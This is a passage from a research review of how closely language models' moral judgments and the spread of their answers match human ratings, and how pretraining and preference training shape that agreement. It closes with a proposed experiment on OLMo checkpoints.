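Nine of the ten values mentioned most often were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 81.6% of all the values models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The average normalized entropy of the values mentioned for a dilemma was .57 for people and .46 for models, and the difference was largest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

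Thirty-two explanations from one model can be expected to cover a somewhat narrower range than explanations from 32 different people. The prompt also asked the models for a concise explanation, whereas commenters could bring up anything that bothered them. The comparison is still informative for anyone who treats runs as simulated participants, because they are substituting repeated runs of one model for different people.

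### A remedy that uses human values

The team's remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values a model stresses from one run to the next, for example honesty in one and family harmony in another. For each topic, the researchers estimated how often commenters appeal to each of the 60 values, allowing only moderate departures from the overall frequencies. Before each run, the program drew a few values at random according to these estimates, gave each a weight, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them.

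This reduced the average distance from .22, the panel's score, to .08. In the most divided bin, the distance fell from .31 to .05. The share of the models' top ten values dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the entropy of the values rose to .52. Profiles built from the six moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, so the extra detail in the 60 values seems to matter.

An average gap of .08 is about what a second group of commenters would produce. The figure of .05 is harder to explain because, with 32 independent runs, even a model whose underlying probability equaled the human share would typically miss by .07 on an evenly divided dilemma. The result is possible if divisive posts attracted many more comments than the rest, but it needs to be replicated on new data.

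The profiles also came from commenters' explanations for the same collection of dilemmas. The method therefore needs human data on each topic, and its success doesn't show that a model could predict how people would divide over a topic without such data.

### Whose norms the models match

Even a perfect match to a norm shows agreement with only one population. Mickelberg, Clifford, Schröder and Strimling all recruited Americans, mostly online, so the high correlations on their items show agreement with Americans.

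*Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which students from 41 cultural groups ranked how much moral concern different beings deserve. They largely agreed on ranking family at the top and murderers at the bottom, but only 21 of the groups placed foreigners and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. American norms may therefore be a fair guide to other countries' views of extreme cases but a poor guide to their views of cases in between.

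In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari (2026) used questionnaires about values instead of vignettes to test whether models' answers reflect how moral values differ between countries. In the surveys, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from 1 to 5 on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The team weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating each question ten times.

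For country $c$, let $h_{ck}$ be the human average on value $k$ and $m_{ck}$ the model's estimate. The team measured the overall error as the Euclidean distance

$$D_c = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6} (m_{ck} - h_{ck})^2}$$

An error of half a point on every value gives a distance of 1.22. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much moral concern people express in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

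This distance depends only on averages, so variation among the ten answers to a question does not affect it. That is reasonable here, because a model asked for a country's average should give the same answer every time. Repeating each question made the estimates steadier but added no information about disagreement among Nigerians or Moroccans.

The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, then questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western values, so the language of the prompt was not the main cause. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, produced the same pattern in data from 63 countries.

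Two features of the human data could make the models' errors look larger than they are. People who answer online surveys in poorer countries may be more educated and better connected than their neighbors. People in some countries also choose high numbers more readily on any scale, and a model whose ratings didn't reflect this would seem to underestimate almost every value there. Neither feature would easily explain why the models underestimated purity more than care.

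*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared models with 100 people in each of six languages, and no model matched people on every moral foundation. Models developed in China also seem to have a Western tilt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that their answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese or asking them to answer as a Chinese person made only a small difference.

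### The same vignettes in nine languages

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked models for their own judgments in different languages, rather than asking them about the people who speak those languages. In his main study, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated the acceptability of 39 vignettes from 1 to 5 in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali.

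He suggested that people who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes more forgivingly, and that models may pick this up from text in their language. In one vignette, a driver pays a police officer who has falsely accused him of running a red light. In the explicit version, contesting such charges rarely works, while in the ambiguous version, outcomes vary. Nine control vignettes, such as one about faking illness to skip a friend's party, did not involve institutions.

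For each vignette, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each of the nine languages over all six models and their repeated runs, then calculated the standard deviation of the nine averages. Among the ambiguous vignettes, this standard deviation ranged from 0.04 for hiring a relative over a better candidate to 0.34 for paying the police officer. It averaged 0.18 for the ambiguous versions and 0.15 for the explicit ones. This difference, which was the main one he had planned to test, was not significant (p = .086), but the ambiguous vignettes did vary more between languages than the controls (p = .007).

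The ratings also did not correlate significantly with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom across all nine languages (r = .16, p = .21). The correlation was significant when he left out Chinese (r = .52, p = .03), but he decided to do so after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis for another study.

With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. In Powdthavee's first study, with 48,128 ratings, the effect of language was highly significant (p < .001) but accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance. The ratings came from six models, and more runs would not make the effect larger or more representative of any group of people. The choice of model mattered more than the language. On that study's Mandarin vignettes about institutions, DeepSeek's average rating was 2.36, compared with 2.84 for four Western models.

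Powdthavee collected no human ratings, so his results can't show whether a model agrees with Danes or Bengalis. They do limit how closely it could agree with both. If the two populations' average ratings differ by one point and a model's ratings in the two languages differ by 0.2, the model's differences from the two human averages must add up to at least 0.8 points.

### When a model needs to reproduce the spread

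If a researcher wants only an average and the model's rating is close to the norm, it may not matter that ten runs gave the same number. Strimling's team told the models to estimate an average, and a good estimate of an average should not change from run to run.

This defense is sound when the researcher needs average ratings for individual vignettes, for example to choose materials or to estimate ratings for vignettes that nobody has rated. The averages must still be right for the population being studied, and Zewail's results are a reason to check this outside the West.

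The defense fails for yes-or-no questions, because the average determines the whole distribution. If 60% of people say yes and a model says yes 95% of the time, its average is off by 35 percentage points. A researcher could instead ask the model what percentage of people would say yes, but Russo's team ran a different test, and a model that did well on one wouldn't necessarily do well on the other.

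The defense also fails when researchers use simulated participants to plan an experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two conditions at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

participants, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers within a condition. On the elevator item, $s$ was 1.78 among Schröder's volunteers and 0.19 across the runs of GPT-4o-mini. To detect a half-point difference, a researcher would need about 200 people per condition, but the model's spread would suggest three. The model's spread would also inflate Cohen's $d$ for that difference from 0.28 to 2.6, as happened in Park's repeat of the scarf experiment.

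The narrow spread of the models' answers affects differences between subgroups most. If two equally large groups have averages that are $D$ apart, the gap contributes $D^2/4$ to the variance of all the answers, so $D$ can't be more than $2s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of all the answers. With a standard deviation of 0.19, simulated liberals and conservatives could differ by at most 0.38 points on the elevator item, whereas real ones could differ by up to 3.56. Prompts that assign each run an identity might widen the spread, but Russo's personas brought the models no closer to people. Dillion's high correlations in every gender and age group don't show that models can reproduce subgroup differences, since those groups largely agreed with one another.

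A pilot with thirty people can estimate a missing standard deviation with a typical error of about 13%, if their ratings roughly follow a bell curve. If those people were split into two groups of 15, the difference between the groups' average ratings of the elevator item would have a standard error of 0.65 points, which is too large to detect any but a very wide gap.

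## What pretraining and post-training each contribute

The model whose ratings correlated at .95 with people's had been through post-training, and its prompt contained 16 acts with people's ratings. The agreement could have come from pretraining, from post-training or from the examples. The examples can't have supplied most of it, because 16 ratings show how people use the scale but not whether taking a parking spot is worse than shouting at a waiter. Dillion's study can't separate the other two sources, because it tested the model only after post-training.

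To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would have to give the same vignettes to a base model and its tuned version under the same conditions, then compare both sets of ratings with human ratings. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Cho and colleagues came close, with new human ratings and both versions of three models. But base models do poorly when asked for a number on a scale, so the team compared the versions only through their internal activations. A poor rating from a base model is also hard to interpret, because the model may have the relevant information about morality but fail to answer the question.

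The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from older models that never had preference training, from the internal activations of base models, and from comparisons of base and tuned models on other tasks.

### Ratings from models without preference training

The earliest evidence comes from BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) took verbs that earlier work had identified as positive, neutral or negative, put them into questions such as "Should I lie?", and turned the questions into embeddings. They then found the direction along which these embeddings varied most and used a new phrase's position along it as the phrase's moral score.

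Twenty-nine students and 234 online participants answered 117 yes-or-no questions about actions such as killing time or loving one's parents. The share of "yes" answers gave each question a graded score. BERT's scores correlated at .78 with the students' and at .79 with the online group's. Dillion and colleagues cite the .79 from the version of the paper published in 2022.

BERT was not trained on graders' preferences, so this agreement did not come from them. Pretraining was not its only source, however, because the team used SBERT, a version trained further on pairs of sentences to produce better embeddings. The agreement also depended on which verbs the team used to define the direction. With randomly chosen verbs, the scores correlated moderately with people's at best, and some sets of verbs produced no correlation. The selected verbs thus provided some of the guidance that rated examples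 provide in a few-shot prompt.

BERT's scores also separated good from bad better than they made finer distinctions. The paper prints scores for 26 phrases, and both groups approved of ten of them. Among those ten, BERT's scores correlate at −.15 with the students'. For instance, BERT gave helping old people only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the two groups gave it 0.8 and 0.9. Ten phrases are too few for a firm estimate, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of good deeds showed the same weakness.

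BERT's moral direction usually ranked the better of two statements higher, even when their wording differed only slightly. It did so in 84% of 966 pairs from the ETHICS collection, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. Guessing would give 50%.

A much higher correlation may also come from a base model. In the rewording experiment by Schröder and colleagues, the ratings of Llama-3.1 70B correlated at .99 with people's on the 30 original items. They call this model "the foundation model behind CENTAUR", which could mean the base or the tuned version. It was probably the base version, since Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compare Centaur with the Llama-3.1 70B base model in *SIMBENCH*, but this is not confirmed.

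If the model was the base version, pretraining and a few rated examples are enough for a correlation of .99, and post-training can add almost nothing on this measure. But a rater who only sorted acts into good and bad would also have reached .99 on the 13 items analyzed earlier, so the result would show only that a base model can tell good acts from bad ones.

Llama's ratings also changed more with the rewordings than the two OpenAI chat models' ratings did. Post-training might make ratings more rigid, but the models also differ in maker, size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

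### Moral distinctions inside base models

Base models have internal signals for moral distinctions before any post-training. Yu and colleagues found a usable direction for each of five moral foundations in all seven of their base models, though some were weak. Those directions must have come from predicting text.

A model's moral foundation directions may form early in pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) traces six of them through 37 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, from the start of pretraining to step 36,000. The researchers measured the average cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.29 at the last of these checkpoints and about 0.26 in the fully trained model. The arrangement was therefore nearly in place by step 36,000, and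 the researchers conclude that later training mostly strengthened the directions within that arrangement.

Post-training affects these signals differently in different models. Cho's team measured the correlation between sentences' positions on a model's moral direction and their positions on the grammar direction. This correlation did not differ significantly between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, but it differed by 1.07 between those of Mistral-Small 24B. Because correlations range from −1 to 1, a difference that large means the correlation was positive in one version and negative in the other.

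In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied the parts of a model that produce a verdict. They tested base and tuned versions of seven models on pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Each phrase is followed by "is morally", and the model favors a continuation such as "justified" or "wrong".

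The team studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They copied each head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved, which gave a profile of which heads matter most. The profiles of a base model and its tuned version correlated at .88 to .96 in six of the seven pairs, and at .78 in Qwen2.5-7B. Post-training therefore largely preserved this profile, although the base model's most influential head remained among the tuned model's top ten in only four of the seven pairs.

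Both versions received the same plain text, without the chat format that tuned models normally use. However, the comparison covers only part of the process. Removing the ten attention heads that the team had identified as most important reduced a model's preference by a fifth to a quarter. The same heads also contributed to judgments about manners and prudence, so they are not specific to moral judgment.

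Similar profiles don't guarantee similar ratings either. If post-training pushed every verdict one point toward condemnation, the same heads could still account for the differences between phrases while all the ratings moved further from people's. To connect this work with item-level agreement, researchers would need ratings as well as profiles from the pretrained and post-trained versions.

### Biases that appeared after post-training

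To find the source of omission bias and the bias toward "no" in moral choices, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 in their fourth study: the pretrained model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

This is good evidence that the usual post-training introduced the biases in Llama. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, attributes them to training on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. Centaur's result suggests that whether further training causes these biases depends on the kind of training.

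The pretrained model's lack of bias is weaker evidence that it decides as people do. A program that answered "yes" and "no" at random would say yes to each version of a question half the time, so its measured bias toward "no" would be zero. It would also choose action and inaction equally often. Ruling this out for the pretrained model would require checking that its answers follow people's from one dilemma to the next.

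These were also choices about what to do, whereas the high correlations come from ratings on a scale. In Huang's tests of newer models, ratings were much less sensitive to format than forced choices. Post-training could therefore distort a model's advice about a dilemma while leaving its ratings of short vignettes almost unchanged.

### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

SimBench, the benchmark built by Hu and colleagues, compares models with whole groups of people on a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to the Moral Machine, and the team used it to test 45 models. Each model received a description of a group and had to predict how the group's answers were distributed. The score for question $i$ is

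$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P_i, Q_i)}{\overline{TV}(P, U)}\right)$$

where $TV$ is the total variation distance, $P_i$ is the people's distribution and $Q_i$ is the model's prediction. The denominator is the average distance, over the whole dataset, between people's answers and an even split $U$. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0 on average. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.90.

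The team compared the scores of 13 base models with those of their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as human disagreement grew, disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divisive questions. The correlation between entropy and gain was −.94, but this was calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, so the relationship for single questions is probably weaker.

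On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. This is very close to the 75% threshold above which always giving the majority answer is more accurate than predicting an even split, as in the comparison with Reddit verdicts. The match is only approximate because SimBench includes questions with more than two options. Still, it suggests that base models may have done better on divisive questions simply because their predictions were vague, and a vague prediction resembles disagreement. Showing that base models capture human disagreement would require evidence that they can distinguish a 60–40 split from a 40–60 one.

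If people's ratings follow a bell curve on the nine-point scale from −4 to 4, the crossover at an entropy of 0.8 corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of 1.4 points. By this estimate, tuning would help a model predict the spread of ratings for Mickelberg's item about cleaning a bookshelf (standard deviation 1.21) but hurt its prediction of the spread for the item about forgiving a partner who cheated (1.95). A tuned model might still predict the second item's average rating better than its base version would.

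Hu and colleagues also divided the average effect of tuning into two parts. The narrowing of the models' answers subtracted 1.74 points, and everything else about tuning added 6.46, for a net gain of about 4.7. They think the gain probably comes from better instruction-following.

Some of that gain may instead come from how the team obtained the predictions. For base models, it read the probability of each answer option directly. It asked tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, because they did better that way. This tests each kind of model in the format that suits it best, but the comparison then varies both training and question format. Stating percentages is also a different task from answering the question.

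The effect of tuning also depends on model size. Above about 10 billion parameters, tuned models consistently beat their base versions, with exceptions such as OLMo-2 13B, but smaller tuned models often did worse than their base versions. The tuned version of OLMo-2 7B scored −21.36, much worse than an even split. Results from a single small model could therefore be misleading about the general effect of tuning.

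### Why preference training narrows answers

Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing by the different goals of the two kinds of training. Pretraining makes the model's distribution $q$ approach the distribution $p$ of the text by minimizing

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If 40% of writers give some answer and the model gives it a probability close to zero, the term for that answer in the training loss becomes very large. The model therefore has to give some probability to every answer that people give, so this kind of training is called mass-covering.

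Learning from human preferences reverses the roles of model and target by minimizing $D(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a target distribution that favors highly graded replies. An answer the model never gives now adds nothing to the sum. If the target is 60% yes and 40% no, a model that always answers yes has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. Under the pretraining measure, the same model's loss would be infinite. This kind of training is called mode-seeking because a model can have a low loss even if it concentrates on one common answer, or mode, and leaves out the others.

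The order of the distributions can't be the whole explanation. Both measures are zero when the model matches its target exactly, and a large model can easily match a target with two options. The target itself has also changed. If $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, then

$$\sigma(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

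where $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The odds of one answer over another are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the starting model matches people and the reward favors the majority answer enough to multiply its odds by 12.7. A 60 to 40 split then becomes 95 to 5, which moves the model .35 away from people in total variation distance. A 95 to 5 split becomes 99.6 to 0.4, a move of less than .05. The same reward therefore moves the model much further from people where they are more divided, as in SimBench.

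Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, examined this problem in general. If the starting model already matches people's responses, any reward that prefers some responses to others moves the model away from them, even if the reward perfectly reflects what people like. If the starting model doesn't match people, preference training brings it to an exact match only when

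$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p_H(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c$$

where $p_H$ is the distribution of people's responses and $c$ is a constant for each prompt. Graders would have to reward each response according to how much the starting model underestimates it. Graders choose the reply they like better, and there is no reason for their choices to follow this formula. The team found no consistent evidence that they do in three widely used sets of preference data.

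They also trained versions of Qwen and Llama on ordinary replies that people had written in online forums. When they gave more weight to the replies that readers preferred, the models assigned lower probability to new human replies than models trained with equal weights did. The same happened when they favored unpopular replies or assigned unequal weights at random. So unequal weighting alone can move a model away from how people write. The experiment didn't test moral ratings.

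The formula for $\sigma$ also shows how preference training could change an average rating. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger preference training. The model's average rating $m$ of a vignette then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{d\lambda} = \operatorname{Cov}(y, r)$$

which is the covariance, under the model's current distribution, between the rating and its reward. If graders prefer replies that condemn bad acts strongly and praise good ones warmly, the ratings move toward the ends of the scale. This would produce exaggeration like GPT-4o-mini's, although that model could also have acquired it in pretraining.

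### Predicting what individual people answer

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about post-training than SimBench did. It presents Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything that one person saw and answered in a session.

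The team measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer the person gave. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. The average effect was small, with a $d$ of 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

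The effect has grown in newer models. For instruction tuning in the Qwen family, $d$ rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the widening gap does not reflect a general decline.

Moral judgment is a minor part of this collection. Two of the datasets that Psych-201 added to its predecessor, the Moral Machine and the dilemmas from Cheung's team, are labeled as moral judgment, and both ask for choices instead of ratings on a scale. The drop appeared in every domain the researchers compared and was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language. The average of 0.11 therefore can't serve as an estimate for vignette ratings.

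Psych-201 and SimBench seem to disagree about whether tuning makes models more or less like people, but both results can hold. One reason is the scoring. If a share $P(y)$ of people give answer $y$ and a model assigns it probability $Q(y)$, the average score over individuals is

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$$

Pretraining minimizes this same quantity, but on ordinary text instead of experimental answers. A confident wrong prediction can make it very large, whereas total variation distance never exceeds 1. The table shows invented predictions for two yes-or-no questions, one where people agree and one where they are divided.

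| People's answers | Model | Prediction | Total variation distance | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | Base | 70/30 | .25 | 0.40 |
| 95/5 | Tuned | 97/3 | .02 | 0.20 |
| 60/40 | Base | 70/30 | .10 | 0.70 |
| 60/40 | Tuned | 90/10 | .30 | 0.98 |
| Both questions | Base | | .175 | 0.55 |
| Both questions | Tuned | | .160 | 0.59 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. The tuned model has the better total variation distance and the base model has the better log score, although both measures are computed from the same predictions.

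The targets differ too, since models predict a group's answers in SimBench, while in a Psych-201 transcript they can use one person's earlier answers to predict the next. A base model may be especially good at continuing such a transcript in the same style. The elicitation methods also favor different models, because Binz and colleagues read token probabilities from every model, while Hu's team let tuned models state percentages.

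Overconfidence doesn't account for all of the drop in Psych-201. If tuning only made a model more confident in its top answer, that answer would match people's choices as often as before. But in the experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models' top answers matched people's choices less often, so tuning must have changed some of those answers. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers replaces human habits and errors. This is consistent with the results of Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), who found, according to Yuan and colleagues, that post-trained models behave more as theory recommends in strategic interactions.

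Further training can also bring a model closer to people, as it did with Centaur. Centaur predicted human responses better than its base model on tasks unlike those in its training data ($d$ = 0.28, SE = 0.10). It scored 8.54 on SimBench, better than the Llama base model but worse than the ordinary tuned version (16.56). Hu and colleagues report that Centaur gained by preserving the base model's spread of answers on divisive questions, while the tuned version gained on questions where people agree.

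Centaur did no better than Llama on Schröder's reworded vignettes, so improving on a broad collection of experiments doesn't guarantee better moral ratings.

### An experiment that would separate the contributions

The missing comparison would not be hard to run. It needs new vignettes, a model whose developers have released checkpoints from every stage of training, and the same method of obtaining ratings at each stage.

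The open OLMo models are well suited to separating the effects of pretraining and post-training. Researchers can download checkpoints from pretraining, the finished base model, and the versions after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The training data are also public, so researchers can search them for the vignettes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) took a similar approach, tracing the moral answers of OLMo-2 32B to matching passages in its training data. Most of those passages matched the model's reasoning and explanations, and few matched its final decisions, so there was little sign that it had copied those decisions.

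As in a test for contamination, the vignettes should be unpublished, ordinary sentences at every level of severity, including pairs that differ by only a few words. About 100 people should rate each vignette.

The number of vignettes needed depends on how small a difference researchers want to detect. Suppose that, among the immoral items, the base model's ratings correlate with people's at .50, the tuned model's at .60, and the two models' ratings with each other at .80. Researchers would then need about 210 immoral items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a similar number of moral items to test the other side of the scale.

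Every version of the model should receive the same prompt, a plain list of rated acts that ends with the new act and a blank. The researchers would then average the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. This format suits base models and may not disadvantage tuned ones, since the tuned models in the Psych-201 study predicted people better without their chat format. A second run in chat format would show how the models behave in normal use.

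The researchers should test the effect of the rated examples separately. They could vary the number of examples from none to 16 and, in another condition, shuffle the ratings among them. If agreement stays high after shuffling, the examples mainly supply the answer format, but if it drops sharply, the model depends on the ratings themselves. The researchers should also use the same examples at every stage, because small differences in procedure can look like effects of training. In the study of OLMo-2 1B's checkpoints, an earlier run without a fixed random seed produced sudden jumps that disappeared when the seed was fixed.

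The most informative result would be the correlation within each valence at each training stage, along with the mean absolute difference and the distance between response distributions. If the base model, given rated examples, already ranks the immoral acts as accurately as the final model does, pretraining supplies the agreement and post-training mainly makes it easier to obtain. If the ranking improves during instruction tuning or preference training, those stages teach the model something about moral judgment itself. If the ranking stays the same while the ratings become more extreme and less varied, post-training has preserved the correlation but made the model a worse substitute for the human raters.
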